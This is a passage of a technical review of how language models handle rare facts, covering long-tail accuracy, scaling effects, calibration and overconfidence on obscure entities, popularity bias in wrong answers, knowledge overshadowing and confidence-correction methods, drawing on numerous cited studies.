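A model can get a rare fact right without having seen it. Asked for the colour of something obscure, models often answer "red" because it's a common answer, and sometimes they're right. In Christoph and colleagues' curve, accuracy is 12% for facts with no matching sentences, which probably reflects such guesses along with mentions that the count missed. A set of rare facts that are easy to guess will therefore look easier than a set of birth dates, even if both appeared equally rarely in the training data.

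#### Duplicated text

A press release copied by 1,000 websites adds as much to a document count as 1,000 separately written articles. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* doesn't correct for copies, so it can't show whether a model learns as much from repeated wording as from varied descriptions. Copies also complicate theories about monofacts, or facts that appear only once, because it is unclear whether a copied fact counts as one.

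### What larger models gain

*When Not to Trust Language Models* concludes that larger models improve mainly on popular facts. GPT-Neo's accuracy on the 4,000 least popular questions rose only from 15% to 16% as the model grew from 6 to 20 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents rose steadily but slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of BLOOM's size. The researchers extended this trend to estimate that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. The estimate is a poor guide to what later models can do, because it extends the trend far beyond the data and assumes that only size changes.

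Whether the head or the tail gains more can also depend on how one measures the gain. Between LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B, both base models, accuracy on *Head-to-Tail* rose from 19.0% to 25.9% in the head and from 5.4% to 8.7% in the tail. The increase was larger in the head in percentage points (6.9 compared with 3.3) but larger in the tail in relative terms (61% compared with 36%). LLaMA 33B did about as well as LLaMA 65B in both the head and the tail.

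The two Wikipedia experiments seem to disagree more directly. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts in at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found consistent gains only on the less frequent facts:

| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, fewer than 1,024 sentences | Accuracy, 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
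| GPT-2 | 209 → 355 | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% |
| Llama | 208 → 360 | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 247 → 406 | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 172 → 432 | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-offs. A fact in 500 sentences counts as infrequent in this table, but a fact in 500 passages is frequent by Gottesman and colleagues' standard. The tests differ too. It's easier to rank a list of statements than to produce an answer from nothing, so Christoph and colleagues' models already did well on frequent facts and had little room to improve. On rare facts in Gottesman and colleagues' test, the models may have been too weak for a modest increase in size to show. (Only about 3% of the questions in the table fall in the last column, so those figures are also noisier.)

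An S-shaped relationship between size and accuracy would produce both results. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found one when they asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how closely the references matched real publications. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(a \log_{10} P + b \log_{10} S + c)$$

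Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and is steepest in the middle. Adding 1 to the quantity in brackets raises a score of 0.02 to about 0.05, a score of 0.50 to 0.73, and a score of 0.95 to 0.98. So the same increase in model size can raise scores slightly on very obscure topics, a lot on moderately obscure ones, and slightly on famous ones.

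Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in scores. The researchers prompted the models with direct instructions, so the models were presumably post-trained. The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect measure of frequency, because a large field has more papers to recall as well as more mentions of each paper.

Large models may also have stored many rare facts that they fail to produce when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models, including the post-trained GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text leading up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact in four ways without that text.

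By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning ("thinking") before answering. The leading models stored popular and rare facts at rates only a few points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Thinking helped most in difficult cases such as rare facts.

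Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. The scoring was the same for popular and rare facts, so it doesn't obviously explain why they differed so much more in recall than in storage. Facts that appear in Wikipedia articles also aren't the rarest, so these models may have stored far fewer of the facts that appear in only one or two documents.

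### Why accuracy doesn't settle calibration

Calibration on rare facts depends on whether a model's confidence falls as far as its accuracy, which these accuracy figures don't show. The largest BLOOM model was right about 25% of the time on questions with 10 matching documents, so it would be overconfident on those questions if its mean confidence were 40% and underconfident if it were 10%.

*Head-to-Tail* offers a hint that models can differ in this respect, because the prompt told them to answer "unsure" when they were not confident:

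| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (post-trained) | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 63% |
| GPT-4 (post-trained) | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 54% |
| LLaMA 65B (base) | Head | 25.9% | 73.8% | 0.3% | 26% |
| LLaMA 65B (base) | Tail | 8.7% | 90.9% | 0.4% | 9% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by more than half from head to tail questions, but it declined to answer far more of the tail questions, so the answers it did give were only somewhat less reliable. LLaMA 65B answered almost everything, and 91% of its tail answers were wrong. It was not necessarily overconfident, because a base model isn't trained to follow an instruction to answer "unsure" and may have assigned very low probabilities to the tail answers it generated. Testing for overconfidence would require comparing those probabilities with its accuracy.

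## Does confidence fall as far as accuracy for rare entities?

In the post-trained models tested so far, confidence seems to fall for rare entities, but by less than accuracy does, which makes the models more overconfident about them. The direct evidence is thin. Most of it comes from a 2024 study of fairly small models, and most newer tests vary the difficulty of the question rather than the rarity of its subject.

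A model can become much less confident about rare entities and still be more overconfident about them. What matters is the difference between the two falls:

$$(c_{\text{tail}} - a_{\text{tail}}) - (c_{\text{head}} - a_{\text{head}}) = (a_{\text{head}} - a_{\text{tail}}) - (c_{\text{head}} - c_{\text{tail}})$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% on common entities and 20% on rare ones, while its mean confidence is 65% and 40%, respectively. Accuracy falls by 40 points but confidence by only 25, so overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) grows from 5 points to 20. The model is therefore less confident about rare entities but more overconfident about them.

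### The YAGO study

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used templates to turn facts from YAGO, a public database, into questions such as "Who founded the business Microsoft?" The questions covered people's birth dates (10,000 questions), the founders of businesses (10,000) and the composers of pieces of music (9,419). For birth dates, the model only had to give the year. The researchers measured an entity's popularity by the number of links to it from other Wikipedia pages.

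The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and measured confidence in two ways. In the first, the model gave several guesses and stated a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. The second, SelfCheckGPT, measured agreement between samples. The model answered the same question several more times, and another model estimated how likely each new answer was to contradict the original. Confidence was one minus the average of these estimates. For example, if four new answers had contradiction probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the confidence would be 0.65.

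#### What changed with popularity

The birth-date result mentioned earlier came from Mistral-7B with SelfCheckGPT and a test set of about 5,000 people. The calibration curve was near the diagonal overall but further from it for less popular people. Calibration varied more between nationalities than between popularity levels. It was satisfactory for American and French people but poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

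Nationality isn't the same as rarity. The Indian and Chinese people in the test may have had fewer links, shared their names with more people, or appeared mainly in texts in other languages, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

The researchers also combined the three relations and divided the answers at each level of confidence into eight groups by popularity. At the same level of confidence, answers about popular entities tended to be right more often than average, and answers about rare entities less often. So the models were more overconfident about rare entities. But they were also overconfident on average. For example, where Mistral-7B's confidence was about 50%, only about 20% of its answers were right. A model could therefore be overconfident even about a popular group whose answers were right more often than average.

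Songs may have fewer links than people, so combining the relations could put more questions about composers in the least popular groups. The curves for birth dates avoid this problem because they cover only one relation. The curves for the countries in which films were made also avoid it, and the researchers reached the same conclusion about popularity from them.

#### How large are the differences?

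Chen and colleagues use strong language. They write that calibration error can be "catastrophically large" for some groups, and they call the grouping loss significant. The measured grouping losses are mostly small. To estimate them, the researchers used a decision tree, which sorted the questions into groups according to the model's internal representation of each question. The table gives calibration loss first and grouping loss second, both multiplied by 100:

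| Model and confidence measure | Birth dates | Founders | Composers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, stated number | 60.4 / 1.61 | 79.3 / 0.88 | 56.8 / 2.10 |
| Mistral-7B, stated number | 139.0 / 0.38 | 143.7 / 0.82 | 94.7 / 9.55 |
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 33.6 / 0.28 | 26.5 / 0.55 | 25.6 / 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 1.34 / 0.21 | 9.65 / 0.03 | 3.84 / 0.95 |

Some of these losses exceed 100, so the researchers evidently added up the squared errors for both outcomes, as Kull and Flach do. Halving a loss, dividing it by 100 and taking the square root gives the typical gap. Mistral-7B's stated confidence on birth dates was off by about 83 points, so the model was nearly certain of answers that were mostly wrong. With SelfCheckGPT, the typical gap was about 8 points, and the grouping loss corresponds to a further 3 points of variation between groups.

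In every case the calibration loss was at least four times the grouping loss, so general overconfidence was a bigger problem for these models than any measured difference between groups.

A small grouping loss doesn't rule out large errors on rare entities, because the estimates are only lower bounds and grouping loss gives small groups little weight. Mistral-7B's grouping loss of 0.21 on birth dates would result if a tenth of the answers at each confidence level were about 10 points less accurate than the average for that level, or if a hundredth of them were 32 points less accurate. So the curves for Indian and Chinese people could be as bad as the researchers describe without raising the total grouping loss much.

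The study doesn't settle how much more overconfident the models were about rare entities, because it presents the results for popularity as curves, without a table of the gaps.

#### Correcting the errors

The researchers then tried two corrections. The standard one adjusts all answers with a single curve. Their own method, which they call reconfidencing, uses a decision tree to sort the questions into eight groups and fits a separate curve for each. They fitted both corrections on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. For Mistral-7B with SelfCheckGPT on composers, the results (again multiplied by 100) were:

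| | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 24.17 | 3.84 | 0.95 |
| One correction for all answers | 20.27 | 0.18 | 1.14 |
| Separate correction for each group | 18.98 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The single correction removed almost all of the calibration loss, but the grouping loss rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.14. The fitted curve may have given the same corrected confidence to answers that originally had different ones, which would mix more kinds of question at each confidence level. The rise may also be partly noise. For LLaMA-7B on the same relation, the grouping loss rose much more, from 4.67 to 8.83, and separate corrections reduced it to 0.93.

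The correction and the estimate of grouping loss both look for groups in the same internal representations, so a grouping loss of zero shows only that the correction removed the differences this method can find. The Brier score is a better test because it doesn't depend on any choice of groups. Compared with a single correction, separate corrections lowered it by about 6% on composers but by less than 1% on birth dates (from 10.25 to 10.21).

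Although the tree did not use popularity to form its groups, Mistral-7B's calibration curves for popular and less popular entities moved closer to the diagonal than with the single correction. The internal representations may therefore contain some information about how much the model has learned about an entity.

When the researchers tested LLaMA-13B on existing question sets, separate corrections did slightly better than a single one on SciQ and TriviaQA, which ask mainly about specific things, but worse on TruthfulQA and a set of medical questions, which call for longer answers. The researchers concluded that their method suits questions about entities. These sets, with only 817 to 1,000 questions each, may also have had too few examples to fit eight curves well.

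### Evidence that confidence does fall

Several results suggest that models are less confident about rare entities. *TailNLG* found higher perplexity for long-tail entities than for head entities. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens of a text, which is different from having low confidence in an answer. A text about a minor cartoonist may have high perplexity because his name is unusual, even if the model is confident about the facts.

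*SpanUQ* (2026), a method for estimating uncertainty about individual parts of a generated text, reports uncertainty scores for Qwen3-14B on biographies. In the method's training data, the average score was 0.48 for people with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000. But in a test set balanced by popularity, every group averaged between 0.29 and 0.32. The gap between well-known and obscure people therefore seems to depend a good deal on who is in the sample. The scores also don't show whether uncertainty rose enough to match any fall in accuracy.

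GPT-4's answers on *Head-to-Tail* point the same way, since the post-trained model declined far more of the tail questions than of the head questions.

These findings are compatible with the YAGO study, because the models could be less confident about rare entities and still be overconfident. The disagreement is about how far confidence falls.

A recent survey makes a stronger claim than its source supports. Badhe and colleagues write that error rates rise as knowledge becomes less popular, "yet model confidence does not degrade proportionally". They cite Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, who trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. Each dataset contained pairs of competing facts, one of which appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model gave the common fact's answer when asked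 about the rarer one, relative to how often it recalled the common fact correctly. This rate followed:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Here $P$ is how many times more often the common fact appeared, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants.

This law describes competition between two facts rather than the popularity of a single fact, so a fairly common fact can lose out to an even more common one. The paper's main text also measures only errors, not how confidence changes with popularity. The claim about confidence could still be true, as the YAGO results suggest, but the cited experiments don't establish it. Elsewhere in the survey, Badhe and colleagues write that post-training leads models to hedge or decline when asked obscure questions, which suggests that the models' confidence responds to rarity.

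### The result depends on how confidence is measured

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, show how much the choice of measure matters. One question asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Another asks when a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold, an obscure fact about a famous person. The facts are not the rarest, because each question needed sources from at least two websites.

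Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested the calibration of four post-trained models: GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions. They asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but all four models were consistently overconfident.

They then asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the measure of confidence. o1-preview was well calibrated on this test, with accuracy roughly matching confidence. The larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions on both tests.

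Both tests probably exaggerate overconfidence, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Claude models also did poorly on SimpleQA, so the questions are hard for other models too, but that doesn't remove the bias. The answer frequencies of o1-preview roughly matched its accuracy despite this selection, so the model might have looked underconfident on similar unfiltered questions. Wei and colleagues also matched answers by their exact text, so different wordings of the same answer counted separately, which lowers this measure of confidence.

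*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) used stated confidence to compare calibration on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an older and easier set. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.45 on SimpleQA and 0.07 on TriviaQA. The facts in SimpleQA are probably rarer on average, but the questions in the two sets were also chosen differently, so the gap can't be attributed to rarity alone.

PopQA avoids this kind of selection, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) used it to compare ways of measuring confidence. The table shows averages for a group of instruction-tuned models and a group of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

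| Confidence measure | ECE, instruction-tuned | AUROC, instruction-tuned | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Attention score | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The confidence levels that models stated as numbers had a high ECE and did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. Token likelihoods also had a high ECE, but they separated right answers from wrong ones well, so they do fall when the model is likely to be wrong.

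The attention score, which comes from the model's attention weights, has a very low ECE but hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. A score that stayed close to the model's average accuracy on every question would produce this pattern. It would be too high for rare entities and too low for popular ones, so the measure with the best ECE could be among the worst calibrated for rare entities.

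*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) fitted a single correction to stated confidence and cut the ECE on PopQA from 0.618 to 0.029. The original error must have been mostly overconfidence, unless the model answered more than 60% of the questions correctly. Here too, the corrected ECE averages over popular and unpopular entities, so confidence could still be miscalibrated for the unpopular ones.

### Hard questions and easy questions

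If rare facts are simply hard questions, research on difficulty suggests what to expect. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* looked for this effect in a preregistered study of 11 post-trained models. Over all the question sets, the models stated a mean confidence of 88% and answered 79% of the questions correctly.

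That average conceals large differences. Here are the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on four of the sets:

| Question set | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school logic (LSAT-AR) | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |

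GPT-4o was overconfident by about 50 points on the logic questions, while o3, for which they were easy, was underconfident by 15 points. Every model except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that gets 97% of its answers right can be overconfident by at most 3 percentage points, but it can be underconfident by much more. The same is true for head facts that a model almost always gets right, so a shift from underconfidence in the head to overconfidence in the tail wouldn't by itself show that rarity has any special effect.

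The researchers also designed LifeEval, a test in which they could change only the difficulty. They told a model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to estimate the age at death and state its confidence that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from US government life tables. When the estimate had to be within one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Widening the range from 1 to 20 years therefore raised confidence by 46 percentage points and the true probability by 82.

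As questions got harder, confidence fell much further in some models than in others. The slope of overconfidence against difficulty measures this. A slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it falls as far as accuracy. The slope averaged 0.73 for six chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, had a slope of almost exactly 1, so its confidence stayed near 80% however hard the question was.

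Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of memorisation in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7's slope was also low, at 0.18.

These results are for stated confidence. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly worse calibrated. However, the models had reasoned in writing before choosing an option. Once a model has written that the answer is C, it will give the letter C a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

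*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty when 12 models estimated their own chances of success on standard and hard tasks. Every model was more overconfident on the hard tasks. The GPT model's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 11 points on standard tasks and 37 on hard ones. The Claude model's mean confidence was 3 points below its accuracy on standard tasks and 20 points above it on hard ones.

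Still, a model's confidence might respond less to rarity than to difficulty that is visible in the question. In LifeEval, the difficulty is visible because guessing an age at death to within one year is obviously harder than guessing it to within 20. A question about a minor cartoonist's birthplace has the same wording as one about Picasso's, so the model has to judge from what it has learned whether it knows the answer.

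### What newer tests measure

Comparable figures for confidence and accuracy, broken down by entity popularity, are hard to find for newer models. Two tests from 2026 come close, but they measure somewhat different things.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models including Llama and Claude to recommend items from a catalogue, and checked whether the items were in it. Mean stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in every condition. Because confidence varied so little, a model's accuracy with a given catalogue mainly determined whether it was overconfident or underconfident. A model that behaved this way on factual questions would be overconfident about rare entities and might be underconfident about common ones.

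The wording of the prompt also changed stated confidence. With one alternative prompt, Claude's mean confidence on a catalogue from the review site Yelp fell from 67% to 53%, even though more of its recommendations were valid. The same change raised Llama's confidence from 75% to 86%. A small difference in stated confidence between common and rare items would therefore be hard to interpret without trying several prompts.

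*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports confidence by the popularity of the option a model chose, not of the entity in the question. Accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular, but average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. Accuracy as low as 3% probably reflects how the researchers selected the options.

On this test, the worst overconfidence came with famous names. That doesn't contradict the YAGO study, because a model can answer a question about an obscure person with a famous name. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) therefore measures the popularity of the entity in the question separately from that of the answer. It uses the probability of the generated answer as its measure of confidence.

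## Why do some wrong answers about rare entities get high confidence?

The usual explanation is that a model links a rare entity only weakly to the fact in question, so it gives a better-known answer instead of the right one. Experiments that control the training data support this as an explanation of wrong answers. Whether an answer's fame also makes the model too confident in it is less clear. This seems to happen for some models and some kinds of question, but other results suggest the opposite.

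### The proposed mechanism

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises researchers' account of how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, recalls a fact such as where a little-known basketball player was born. The first layers combine the pieces of the player's name into one internal representation at the name's last token. The following layers work like a lookup table and add what the model has learned about the player. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then copy the birthplace to the position where the model is about to answer.

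If few documents mention the player's birthplace, the lookup adds little to the probability of the right town. The rest of the prompt still makes some answers more likely, because phrases about basketball players and birthplaces often appear near the names of large American cities. Since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, a low probability for the right town leaves more for other places, and a large city may get much of it.

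Nothing described so far makes the model overconfident. Suppose 5% of players were born in Chicago and no other city had a larger share. A model that had no information about a player would do best to answer "Chicago" with 5% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated, even though it would be wrong 95% of the time and its wrong answer would nearly always be a more famous city than the right one.

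Explaining overconfidence requires a further step that raises Chicago's probability from 5% to, say, 60%. The proposal is that familiarity does this, because the model has learned from so many texts about Chicago that it gives the city more probability than its information about this player justifies. Testing this requires showing that fame raises confidence more than it raises accuracy, not just that wrong answers tend to be famous.

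### Films, songs and basketball players

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, later revised as *Popular but Wrong*. They asked models who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309). The revised version covers six instruction-tuned models. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page about it. They also counted co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the entity in the question and the one in the answer.

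All six models were overconfident on all three sets. The table gives accuracy first and mean confidence second, in percent:

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.5 / 90.4 | 36.4 / 79.0 | 13.4 / 60.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.1 / 81.7 | 25.5 / 77.7 | 9.8 / 74.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94.2 / 98.6 | 71.9 / 94.7 | 35.0 / 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.0 / 75.4 | 11.7 / 78.8 | 4.2 / 78.6 |
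| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.9 / 87.7 | 24.7 / 86.5 | 7.4 / 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.7 / 87.7 | 18.5 / 84.4 | 7.8 / 79.7 |

Confidence here is the mean of the answer's token probabilities, which can be high even when the model gives a low probability to the one token that determines whether the answer is right. The mean may also be higher for famous names. Once a model has generated "Steven Spiel", the rest of the name is almost certain, while the rest of an obscure surname may be harder to predict.

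In the original version, which tested the first three models, overconfidence was lower on questions about more popular entities, because accuracy rose faster with popularity than confidence did. This agrees with the YAGO study.

Ni and colleagues also suggest that a familiar question can make a model confident even when it doesn't know the answer. Their evidence is that the popularity of the question's entity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy in seven of nine comparisons. But this comparison isn't quite fair, because an answer is only right or wrong, which limits how strong a rank correlation with accuracy can be, while confidence can take any value. ChatGPT got 95% of the film questions right in that version, so no measure of popularity could have a correlation above about 0.39 with its accuracy. The actual correlations were 0.13 with accuracy and 0.21 with confidence.

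#### Are the wrong answers more popular than the truth?

The paper's headline finding is that models tend to replace the right answer with a more popular one. For ChatGPT, this depends on the kind of question. When its answer was wrong, the median popularity of that answer and of the right one were:

| Questions | ChatGPT's wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 5 | 21 |
| Songs | 39 | 31.5 |
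| Basketball | 186 | 75 |

When ChatGPT got a basketball player's birthplace wrong, it typically named a far better-known city. For songs, the difference in popularity between the wrong and right answers was small, and for films, the wrong director was usually more obscure than the real one. ChatGPT may have made up or garbled some of those directors' names. In at least part of their analysis, the researchers gave a popularity of zero to names they couldn't find in Wikidata.

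The other five models show a similar divide. Their wrong answer was more popular than the correct one in 69% to 79% of errors on basketball, but in only 48% to 64% on films and 44% to 60% on songs. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the correct answers to other questions, the figure would be about 50%. So the errors skew clearly toward popular answers on the basketball birthplace questions, and at most modestly on films and songs.

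Another result suggests that the models were guessing large cities. On film and song questions, the best predictor of accuracy was usually how often the question's entity and the right answer appeared together (their co-occurrence). On basketball questions, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B did best when the right answer was a well-known city. With the other measures of popularity controlled for, accuracy had a correlation of 0.26 for Llama and 0.32 for Qwen with the city's popularity, compared with 0.14 and 0.07 with co-occurrence. But a perfectly calibrated model that knew nothing about the players would also guess large cities, so these guesses alone don't show miscalibration.

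#### Does popularity raise confidence in wrong answers?

Ni and colleagues tested this by measuring the partial correlation between confidence and the answer's popularity among wrong answers only, controlling for co-occurrence and the popularity of the question's entity. For Qwen2.5-7B on films, the correlation was 0.310, so more popular wrong answers tended to get higher confidence. ChatGPT showed no sign of this, with correlations of −0.112, −0.014 and −0.100 on the three sets. On basketball, where wrong answers were most clearly more popular than the correct ones, the correlations were close to zero or mixed across the models.

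Co-occurrence was more consistently related to confidence, even when the answer was wrong. For example, a model might name an actor or producer as a film's director because many texts mention that person together with the film. The link between co-occurrence and confidence didn't weaken as Qwen2.5 grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but the link between the answer's own popularity and confidence weakened somewhat for films, from 0.310 to 0.242.

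Popular answers may be right more often, so a positive correlation between popularity and confidence doesn't by itself show overconfidence. A better test compares the popularity of right and wrong answers that received similar confidence. If popularity inflates confidence, the wrong answers should be more popular. The revised version gives the numbers for this test, with each open model's answers split into four equal groups by confidence.

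Whether wrong answers were more popular than right ones depended on the model and the subject. On films, Qwen2-7B's wrong answers were more popular in all four groups, by about 6 to 12 language editions on average, and Llama-3-8B's were more popular in three of the four. But Qwen2.5-7B's right answers were slightly more popular in every group. On basketball, only Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B got enough questions right to test. Their right answers were more popular in every group, by 11 to 48 editions, so if anything, they should have been more confident in famous cities relative to obscure ones.

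The groups are broad, so confidence still varies within each. Even so, the proposed link between fame and overconfidence seems to hold for some models' answers about film directors but not for answers about birthplaces. These findings are all correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, and rely on proxies for popularity.

#### Using popularity to correct confidence

Ni and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the popularity measures. This reduced the ECE from 0.356 to 0.050, averaged over the models and question sets. But popularity had little to do with that improvement. The researchers also trained the same network on confidence alone, and tried isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy:

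| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
| Isotonic regression, confidence only | 0.038 | 0.156 | 0.837 |
| Small network, confidence only | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| Small network, confidence and co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |

Almost all of the drop in ECE came from adjusting the general level of confidence, and isotonic regression did this best. Co-occurrence improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones, which lowered the Brier score by a further 22%.

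When a model got fewer than 25% or more than 75% of a set right, the researchers dropped answers until right and wrong ones were equally common. With the original mix of answers, using co-occurrence again lowered the Brier score, from 0.103 to 0.081, but raised the ECE slightly, from 0.031 to 0.041.

Counting co-occurrence is also partly a way of looking up the answer. For films, the median right answer appeared with the film in 9 to 24 Wikipedia articles, depending on the model, while the median wrong answer appeared with it in zero to two. A system that can search Wikipedia for the film and director together could often check the answer directly.

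The researchers therefore also had the models estimate popularity. With these estimates, the network correctly classified 79.0% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 77.1% using confidence alone and 83.7% using measured popularity.

A correction fitted on one kind of question worked less well on another. When the researchers trained the network on one set and tested it on a different one, adding co-occurrence worsened ECE from 0.137 to 0.147. It still improved AUROC from 0.828 to 0.845, which means it helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

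### Competition between facts

Correlations can't show whether a popular answer pushes out the right one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by controlling the training data. They call the effect knowledge overshadowing, and describe it as a change in which probability the model computes:

$$P(\text{rare answer} \mid \text{shared words, distinctive word}) \;\longrightarrow\; P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{shared words})$$

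The model answers as if the word that distinguishes the rare case were missing. For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chat model named Yoshua Bengio, who is a famous machine learning researcher but is Canadian.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language. In one set, five events had the location "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul". The questions differed only in the description of the event, so the model had to use that description to choose between the two answers. Each rare statement appeared only once, however many competitors it had, but the model got it wrong more often as the number of competitors grew. This is good evidence that competition causes errors beyond those caused by rarity alone.

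The Dubai example also shows how competition could produce overconfidence. Suppose a model ignored the descriptions and gave "Dubai" a probability of 5/6, or 83%, for all six events. It would be right on five of the six, so it would be perfectly calibrated on average. But it would be underconfident by 17 points on the five common cases and overconfident by 83 points on the rare one. With 100 competitors instead of five, its confidence in the wrong answer would be 99%. This is only an illustration, because the experiments measured errors and not confidence.

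The effect also grew with the length of the shared text relative to the distinctive part, and with the size of the model. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), found the same trend with size across five fine-tuned models, from Pythia-410M to models with 7 billion parameters. Larger models usually answer more factual questions correctly, and these experiments don't show that they make more errors of this kind on ordinary questions, because the training sets consist of facts chosen to compete with each other.

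Zhang and colleagues also tried to undo the effect when the model generates its answer. Their method hides a word in the prompt, checks which answers remain likely without it, and lowers their scores:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt with the word hidden})$$

If the model names Bengio with or without the word "African" in the prompt, the method lowers his score. The method raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on the invented facts about time from 41% to 65%, so the model had often stored the right answer but failed to produce it. The gains were much smaller on ordinary questions, where LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions. Either overshadowing causes few of the errors on those datasets, or the method misses most cases of it.

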